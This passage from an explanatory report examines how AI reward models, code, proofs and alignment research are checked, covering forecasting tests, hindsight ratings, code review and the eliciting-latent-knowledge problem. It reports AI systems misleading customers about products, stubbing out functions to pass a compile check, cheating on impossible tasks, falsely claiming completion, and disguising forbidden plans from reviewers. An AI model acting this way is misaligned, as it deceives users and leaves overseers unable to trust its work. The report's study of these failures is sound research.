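(Scores in the last two rows are higher because those questions can have more than two outcomes.) Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports a similar gain from training on about 10,000 questions, from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who always said 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The trained model scored marginally above the best general models.

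AI systems now likely forecast as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the superforecasters last gave forecasts for the comparison in 2024. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

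These systems learn from outcomes without needing a rater who can tell a good forecast from a bad one in advance. Developers could test a reward model on the same questions by storing its scores for competing forecasts and checking whether the forecasts it preferred turned out to be more accurate. They would need many questions, because a single outcome says little about one forecast. If the right probability of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

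$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. If q is 70%, a perfect forecast scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. An evaluator would need about 320 independent questions of this kind to make the 95% margin of error as small as that difference. Forecasting the same event on several dates doesn't add independent outcomes, so Ye and colleagues grouped forecasts by event when they calculated margins of error for Forecast-Dojo.

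Small leads on outcome tests can mean little. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that scored 0.254 on 265 forecasting questions, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). But a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both. The training did cut by 31% the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often events happened.

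### Software, research and advice

If a program crashes at once, its developers learn of the fault in seconds, but other faults take much longer to surface. The Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read private data from many websites, entered a public release of the OpenSSL encryption software in 2012 and was discovered only in 2014. Ninety days without a reported problem is good evidence against bugs that ordinary use triggers, but weak evidence against security holes that someone has to look for. Developers find out sooner whether a project's maintainers accept the code, but that decision is another human judgment. One great advantage of software is that developers can run two versions at once for randomly chosen users and compare the results.

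For research, the natural outcome to check is whether another team gets the same result. To test a reward model this way, developers would score a set of papers and pay laboratories to repeat a random sample of the experiments, including those in low-scoring papers. This takes months or years, and a failed repeat may be the second team's fault. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, observe that repeated testing corrects mistakes well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies, and fewer than half of the repeats supported the original finding. Even a successful repeat confirms only that the effect occurs, and the original paper's explanation of it may still be wrong.

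Medical advice can take years to show its effects, and early results can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death, but a large trial found that two of these drugs raised the death rate. A reward model that favoured them would have seemed correct after a few weeks, when the patients' heartbeats had improved, until the trial's death rates showed it was wrong. Policy advice is even harder to check, because a country usually adopts one policy at a time and nobody can observe what the alternative would have done.

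### Rating the same advice twice

People can also judge an outcome themselves, by rating advice again after they learn where it led. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of rating in a simulated shop, where a chatbot could see each product's features but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated what happened next and gave the ratings.

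They then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution in a television, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met it. The researchers also calculated the true utility of each decision. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. The utility of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid.

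| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, customers liked the two chatbots about equally. The one trained on immediate ratings left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, in part because it claimed products had features they lacked. Customers' immediate ratings of it did not correlate significantly with true utility, but their immediate ratings of the other chatbot did.

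Liang and colleagues attribute this to the forecast that every immediate rating includes. A customer who has just heard a chatbot's sales pitch rates the purchase they expect, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

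The argument addresses only the incentive to mislead, so the simulated outcomes can still be wrong. In the shop, a hidden table listed every product's features, so it was easy to work out whether a purchase would satisfy the customer. Nobody has such a table for a new drug. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the drug is harmless, raters will approve it based on mistaken hindsight. Hindsight from real outcomes avoids this problem but exposes people to those outcomes.

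### How many cases without harm are enough?

Some outputs do well almost every time and very occasionally do great damage. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 uses without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses, and more if any harm occurs.

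| Harms seen | Uses needed for a bound of 1% | Uses needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

Even the lower bound may not be reassuring, because a system that people use a million times a day could meet it and still cause 100 harms daily.

The calculation also assumes that future uses resemble the tested ones. Running the same program 30,000 times on similar data provides little evidence about the next program the reward model approves. Further training changes which outputs get high scores, so the count should start again for each new version. Developers can reduce the number of cases needed by testing situations where they expect trouble, but this gives them a harm rate for those situations only. To work out the overall rate, they also need to know how common those situations are.

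### Late answers and missing ones

By the time an outcome arrives, the model that produced the output may be obsolete. If developers replace a reward model every four months and outcomes take two years, they evaluate a model six versions old. Forecasting companies avoid this delay by giving their systems snapshots of old data and testing them on questions with known answers. Developers could likewise have a reward model score old research papers whose results other teams later tried to repeat, provided that its training text ended before those attempts. But people or weaker AI systems wrote most of those papers, so the test may not include the kinds of mistake a newer system makes.

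Another remedy is to use an early substitute for the outcome. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts on future events, and the price gives the crowd's estimate of the probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from prices in busy markets than from final outcomes, because luck affects prices less. But a model that learns from prices also learns the crowd's mistakes, which training on outcomes was supposed to prevent. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes switching from prices to real outcomes to escape the limits and biases of prices.

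Some outcomes can never be observed, because they depend on what people did with the output. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if a court jails the suspect. The same problem arises whenever developers use only the outputs that the reward model scores highly. If they build the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 designs and 90 work, they still don't know how many of the 900 rejected designs would have worked. They could estimate this by building 50 of the rejected designs, chosen at random. If 10 worked, about 180 of the 900 would probably have worked. Developers can't safely do this where a low score might be a correct warning of danger.

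Missing answers can distort even a simple forecasting test. Han and colleagues discarded an average of 35.65% of their questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. If a model were right on 80% of the remaining questions, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 51 to 87%. Waiting longer would recover some of the answers, but it wouldn't help with questions that nobody asks because they are too hard to resolve. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises tests for favouring questions that can be settled with a sports database or climate record over questions about the unfamiliar political situations that worry decision-makers.

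### Other causes of a good result

Unlike a weather forecast, advice can affect the outcome by changing what people do, but many other things affect the outcome too. Suppose that 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover with either of two treatments. If 80% of the patients on treatment A are mild cases, but only 20% of those on treatment B are, then 82% recover with A and 58% with B. A reward model that preferred A would seem to have been right, even though the treatments work equally well. Random assignment avoids this problem, and is often possible for software, sometimes for medicine and rarely for national policy.

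This problem remains even when results on ordinary forecasts are good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes asking whether a party will win an election from asking how its victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Advice depends on the second kind of question. About a year before that essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

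### Harms nobody counts, and measures that become targets

The garage fusion generator would pass any test that measured only its electricity output. Developers can try to catch harms they didn't think to measure by collecting open-ended incident reports and asking outsiders to look for damage. Reports are never complete, which weakens the earlier calculation. If people notice and report only one harm in five, developers need 150,000 uses without a report, instead of 30,000, to bound the rate of harm at 1 in 10,000.

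An outcome, like a consistency check, becomes a weaker test once developers train on it. A coding system trained to avoid corrections within 90 days may learn to write code whose errors stay hidden for longer. Developers could detect this with a measure they keep out of training, such as failures after a year.

Training can go wrong even with a well-designed measure. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities because its expected value is lowest when p equals q. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, however, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The training algorithm rescaled the rewards for each question, which weakened the penalty for being confidently wrong. Without the rescaling, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers turned into gibberish. Ye and colleagues later proved that this kind of rescaling can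 change the probability a model learns to report.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Relying on outcomes to verify outputs means accepting some mistakes, on the assumption that people can learn from them. Staged release keeps the mistakes small, because a hundred people use an output before a million do and it can be withdrawn if something goes wrong. These precautions don't help if anyone can copy a design once it is public, or if a harm appears only at full scale.

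Rare harms make this worse, because developers can't count them without risking them. If a system's true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, developers should expect about three harms in the 30,000 uses they need to establish the bound. They might accept three failed payments but not three released pathogens, which is why Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research lacks safe feedback. Simulations and tests on weaker systems avoid the danger, but someone must then judge whether the results carry over, and that judgement may also be beyond the evaluator's competence.

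### Does a good outcome show that the reward model captured intent?

An output can score well for reasons its developers didn't intend. When Afifi and colleagues let AI models see Polymarket's prices, all the models moved towards the crowd's estimate and none reliably beat it. According to *The copier line*, a forecaster who only repeated the market price would score 70.93 on ForecastBench's index, and 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. Developers who wanted a system that could assess evidence for itself would therefore see most entries score below a forecaster that only copies. Afifi and colleagues dealt with this by hiding prices, but that relied on knowing which shortcut to block.

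A good result for a whole project is also weak evidence about the quality of its parts. A chess engine can win a game despite making blunders that its opponent missed. If a reward model scores each step of a year-long research project, one success at the end can't show which scores were right. To find out, developers would need to compare many projects that differ in only a few steps.

Luck can also produce a good outcome from advice that ignored what the client wanted. If a client asks for a safe pension and an adviser tells them to put all their savings into one company, the client may still get rich. Across thousands of clients, the losses would show that the advice was bad, but only if the developers had chosen to count losses. If they had chosen average wealth instead, a few very large gains could hide the losses.

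Outcomes are therefore better evidence that a reward model is faulty than that it is sound. If high-scoring repairs repeatedly fail in a randomised test, the reward model hasn't learned what the developers want, which includes working software. If the repairs succeed, it may have learned what the developers want, or only what keeps a program running for 90 days.

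## How are AI-written code, proofs and research checked today?

Companies have to accept or reject an AI system's work within days, using whatever checks they have, even though finding out whether it was any good could take a year. Developers also use the results of these checks as labels for training and testing reward models, so a reward model for code, proofs or research may miss the same flaws as the checks.

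### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which someone reviews before merging. Automated tests can check part of the work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, counts an AI system's solution as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. The projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

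The research organisation METR (2026) compared a coding benchmark's automated tests with reviews by project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by that figure. On average, these adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the systems' test scores. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

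Some of these changes were only untidy, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows how much work can remain after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's changes, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four needed better tests of their own, three needed better documentation and one still lacked its main function. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed.

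These findings show what a reward model trained only on test results could miss. They don't establish that AI systems are unable to write acceptable code, because each system had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, and more capable models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest one tested.

Maintainers' verdicts cover more than tests do, but they are noisy. A reward model that approved all 47 human changes, each of which had previously been merged, would have agreed with the reviewing maintainers on only about 32. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a pull request can also be too strict, because they may check for one particular solution and reject other valid ones. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but all 27 came from the same three projects.

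### More code than people can read

Maintainers can only apply their broader standard to code they have time to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the company had reached its target, and about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

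| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Among pull requests reviewed by a person, the share approved without comment rose from a little over half to about 70%. If the company trained a reward model on its merge decisions, an approval without comment would count as much as an approval after careful review.

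Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The share of pull requests merged also stayed flat, but the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient.

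Human review seems to have fallen more because of the volume of work than because people especially trust AI. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, and left about 9% more comments on them.

AI-written code in open-source projects also often gets little human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, and automated agents did much of the review on the rest. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people had made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little previous stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), some projects now require contributors who use AI to disclose it, stay involved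 and take responsibility for the result.

### A million lines in eleven days

A rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, shows what checking can look like when nobody could read all the code in time. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The pull request added more than a million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read them, or well over a year of full-time work. Up to 64 copies of Claude did the translation in 11 days. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude.)

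Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they noticed that new code, which compiled without errors and looked plausible, released a block of memory while another component was still using it. Sumner read some of the output himself and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring fault. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so the code met the stated goal but didn't do what he wanted.

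The main check on the rewrite was Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million individual checks. The suite is written in neither the old version's language nor the new one's, so it could test both in the same way. Sumner merged the rewrite after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests. Sumner had justified the rewrite with a list of bugs in the old version. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed those bugs should be enough for a million lines of code that no person has reviewed.

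Rust addresses part of this objection. Many of the old bugs came from mishandled memory, and Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most mistakes of that kind. But the new version still contains sections that programmers marked as "unsafe", where the compiler can't do this. The compiler also doesn't check whether a function does what its users expect. Kelley's objection still applies to behaviour that neither the compiler nor the tests cover.

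Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found signs that his own copy of Claude Code contains the new version. This use also provides some evidence that the new version works, but little evidence about security holes.

A translated program is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. For a new feature, someone has to decide on the correct behaviour before anyone can write a test. The tests may then miss whatever their writer overlooked, especially if the same AI system wrote both the tests and the feature.

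### What a proof assistant guarantees

Mathematics has a much stronger automatic check than a test suite. A proof assistant such as Lean lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, while a test suite tries a limited number of inputs.

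Lean would stop the earlier mistake of swapping "the limit of these areas" for "the area under the limit". The standard theorem that permits this swap requires the writer to supply one function that is at least as large as every function in the sequence and has a finite area under it. In the earlier example, the nth function has height n between 0 and 1/n. Any function that stays above all of them must grow at least about as fast as 1/x near zero, and the area under 1/x there is infinite. However convincing the step looks, Lean's kernel won't accept it, because the writer can't meet the theorem's condition.

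The kernel's check doesn't depend on how well readers understand the proof. If the kernel accepts a formal proof of 100,000 lines, the theorem follows from the axioms even if no specialist can follow the argument. The kernel could still have a bug, though programmers have written independent versions to guard against that. A writer can also leave a gap with a placeholder, which Lean accepts with a warning, or add an extra axiom. A single command lists everything a proof assumes, so a checker can find both in seconds.

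A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid under Lean's definition of subtraction, but most readers would expect the answer to be −1 and think Lean had confirmed something false.

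A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Suppose an AI system proves that every reactor design meeting twelve conditions is safe, but the third condition contradicts the ninth. No design can meet all twelve, so the theorem is true but useless. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for one example that meets all the conditions.

A formal statement is more likely to differ from what people meant if developers let an AI system write the statement and reward the system whenever Lean accepts its proof. Training would then favour statements that are easier to prove than the ones people wanted. Developers can avoid this by having specialists write the statements first. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but the statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and in a new area of mathematics few people may be able to tell whether those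 definitions are right.

Lean also doesn't measure whether a result matters. It accepts a proof that 1,000,003 + 2 = 1,000,005 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture. A reward model for mathematical research would have to distinguish useful theorems from correct but pointless ones. To make that distinction, developers still need mathematicians' opinions or years of evidence about which results other people use.

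Formal proofs could help test reward models on work that is too hard for any available rater. Developers could give a reward model proofs written in ordinary language, then see whether it prefers those that someone has translated into Lean. But the labels would be imperfect. The Lean version might repair a mistake in the original or take a different route, so the theorem could be true even though the original proof is flawed. And a proof that nobody has managed to translate may be invalid, or may just be too much work to translate.

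Proofs written only in ordinary language still need a competent reader. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi as an example of AI systems producing compelling but false proofs.

### Research whose quality is a matter of judgement

A research paper often contains code and mathematics that reviewers can check in these ways. They must also decide whether the experiment measured the right thing and whether the results support the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a mathematical result. They call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy", much as Cotra did. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. In a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed.

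One historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in it despite a lack of supporting evidence. A reward model trained on their judgements would have given low scores to papers that denied the aether existed.

The paper is about AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It considers a scenario in which developers use AI agents for more and more of this research and rely on the results to decide whether the next system is safe to release. It argues that even if the agents don't sabotage the work, honest mistakes could be enough to make a dangerous system look safe.

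Most of the difficulty in checking alignment research comes from two kinds of judgement. Because the field lacks safe feedback, researchers have to judge how well substitute measures, such as tests of honesty, predict how a system will behave in real use. They also have to combine many findings whose errors may be related. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how the system works, and there is a 10% chance that the theory has a flaw that invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in ten. Assuming independence would then make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if every paper reported its own uncertainty correctly.

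Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why those in AI-written research may be harder to catch. The first is that AIs are trained for human approval. Suppose a typical report contains ten mistakes, eight that reviewers would notice and two that they wouldn't. If training removes 90% of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others, an average of 2.8 remain. The reports look much better to reviewers, who still miss two mistakes in each, and the share of mistakes they catch falls from 80% to 29%.

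This reason has some experimental support. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, people accepted more of a model's wrong programs after the model was trained against an imperfect reward. The other reasons are mostly predictions. AI agents may make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the system being tested. Agents built from the same model may repeat one another's errors. AI agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments.

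Unfamiliar mistakes won't always be harder to find. Once reviewers had seen a revealing file name, they could add such names to a checklist. The danger is greater when a mistake is both unfamiliar and invisible in the finished report, or when reviewers get no second chance because the system has already been released.

The paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives evidence that current systems make false claims, but not that reviewers miss them. In an Anthropic test it cites, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today. To study harder cases, they suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project whose results aren't in the agents' training data, then comparing the agents' conclusions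 with what the original researchers found.

### Automated research with a scoreboard

AI agents have produced useful alignment research on problems that come with a way to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

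Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. They tested each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although the ordinary average is 40%. This discouraged the agents from improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

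For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger as well. When Petri, an automated auditor, held conversations designed to provoke each fault, the methods reduced it in almost every comparison.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

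The experiment also had safeguards against misleading reports. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude checked that the code matched the paper. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions.

A later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model detected in copies of itself. The researchers also say that these agents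 weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' paper as a reason for choosing problems with benchmarks, and don't claim to have refuted it. They say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also describe the benchmarks as only stand-ins for how a system behaves in real use, and didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

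The agents still relied on human judgement, because people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks. If a deception benchmark misses an important kind of deception, a method could score well without addressing it. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, so a method could succeed partly by exploiting the grader's mistakes. The unseen benchmark and the audits make this less likely, but Petri's auditor is also an AI system.

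The researchers also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for the model, which then scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself this time, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the audit results in the main experiment.

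Agents have no benchmark to improve on for faults that nobody has identified yet. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the faults of earlier AI systems to predict which new faults the next one will have. Researchers could test its predictions on past systems, but the answer key would omit any fault that people had never noticed in those systems.

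## Can any behavioural test certify a reward model beyond its evaluators' reach?

An answer key that omits the faults people didn't notice can't show that a reward model misses them too. This is one case of a general argument that no behavioural evaluation (a test based only on inputs and outputs) can certify a reward model on outputs its evaluators can't judge. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

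### Five premises and a construction

1. The evidence about a reward model is finite and behavioural. It consists of some outputs and the scores the model gives them.
2. Whether the model passes depends only on evaluators' verdicts on those outputs.
3. Beyond the evaluators' horizon, some of those verdicts are systematically wrong.
4. The model may be rater-imitating, which means that it predicts what evaluators would approve, mistakes included.
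5. To certify a model is to rule out every rival hypothesis that matters, including that one.

To reach the conclusion, write H for the outputs inside the horizon, V(x) for the evaluators' verdict on output x, expressed as a score, and R*(x) for the true reward. Suppose for simplicity that the evaluators are always right inside the horizon, so that V and R* are equal there. Now build a new reward:

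$$\hat R(x) = \begin{cases} R^*(x) & \text{if } x \in H \\ V(x) & \text{if } x \notin H \end{cases}$$

A test takes outputs x₁, …, xₙ and awards marks a(s, v) for each one, where s is the model's score and v is the verdict. A score that matches the verdict gets full marks. Inside the horizon, R̂ and R* both get full marks. Outside it, R̂ still does, because it copies the verdict, while R* loses marks wherever the verdict is wrong. So for any choice of outputs

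$$\sum_i a(\hat R(x_i), V(x_i)) \;\ge\; \sum_i a(R^*(x_i), V(x_i))$$

Searching for outputs that the model misjudges doesn't help, because R̂ scores perfectly on whatever the search finds. Using the reward to choose the best of n answers and asking the evaluators to judge the choice doesn't help either. R̂ always selects the answer with the highest verdict, so no other reward can select one that the evaluators like better.

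Raters who never studied analysis accept the proof that replaces "the limit of these areas" with "the area under the limit". R̂ also accepts it and passes, while R* rejects it and loses marks, because the test scores agreement with the raters. The always-right model lost to the rater-imitating one in the earlier test on 1,000 pairs for the same reason.

### Not just the problem of induction

David Hume showed that no number of observed cases guarantees the next one. A reward model that scored 10,000 proofs correctly might get the following one wrong, even if an infallible mathematician had marked all 10,000. Tests of bridges and vaccines have the same limit, but reward models also face a further difficulty.

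More testing does help, though, when the marking is infallible. If a reward model makes no mistakes in scoring 300 outputs drawn at random from real use, the same calculation as for rare harms puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 1%. When the marks are evaluators' verdicts, the same result shows only that the model disagrees with the evaluators less than about 1% of the time. If the evaluators are systematically wrong on 20% of these outputs, a model that agreed with them on 300 million outputs would also be wrong on about 20%, and the extra tests would only make that error rate more certain.

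The rival hypotheses also differ from those in ordinary induction, where any function that fits the tests but goes wrong elsewhere is a rival, and most such functions are contrived. For example, a model that gets proofs right except on Tuesdays fits any set of tests run on other days, but nothing in training would produce it. A rival hypothesis for a reward model is that it imitates its evaluators, and training on their labels does push it towards that.

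### The diamond on the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, contains the best-known version of this worry. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video people rate highly. Some plans stop thieves, while others put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the videos look the same.

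Since the system predicted what the camera would show after the tampering, it must in some sense have represented the tampering. So the developers add a component, the reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope its answers will be honest in the other cases too.

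Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" translates what the system has represented about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and gives that as its answer. The person is right in the simple cases, so both reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to detect, because the human simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

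If the model outputs a score instead of an answer, this is the choice between R* and a reward model that imitates its raters. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a single mistake in the training labels would favour the human simulator, since it would reproduce the mistake and the translator wouldn't. They mostly assume perfect labels, because they think developers could eliminate errors in simple cases. Ordinary preference data is further from that assumption because it includes many cases the raters couldn't judge.

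Their method is a game in which one player proposes a way of training the reporter and the other describes a plausible world in which it fails. The second player doesn't have to show that this world is likely, so the game finds ways training could go wrong without estimating how often it would. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists, even for the worst case, at about 50%. But his question was how to train an honest reporter, and a developer might do that, even by luck, without having any behavioural test that could show the reporter is honest.

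### What choices reveal about wants

An older line of work asks what anyone can learn about people's aims from watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which says what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

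$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces the person's observed behaviour, π, whatever the person wants, so the pair fits that behaviour perfectly. For example, π might be a rater's consistent preference for fluent proofs, even flawed ones, over clumsy valid ones.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Valid proofs | Mistakes fluency for validity |
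| Fluent proofs | Correctly picks the more fluent one |
| Clumsy proofs | Always picks the one they want less |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the fluent one out of habit |

All four explanations predict the same choices, so more choices of the same kind won't distinguish them. In this framework, watching the rater in other situations wouldn't either, because a planner can be made to fit any complete record of behaviour. In practice, the resulting loss could be large. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI system does on the rater's behalf, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

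The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this makes matters worse. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the last three rows need little more than that, since they consist of the behaviour plus a short instruction. The explanation in the first row needs a separate account of what the rater wants and of how people make mistakes. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so the simplicity of an explanation can't show whether the rater wants something or its opposite. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a settled definition of that.)

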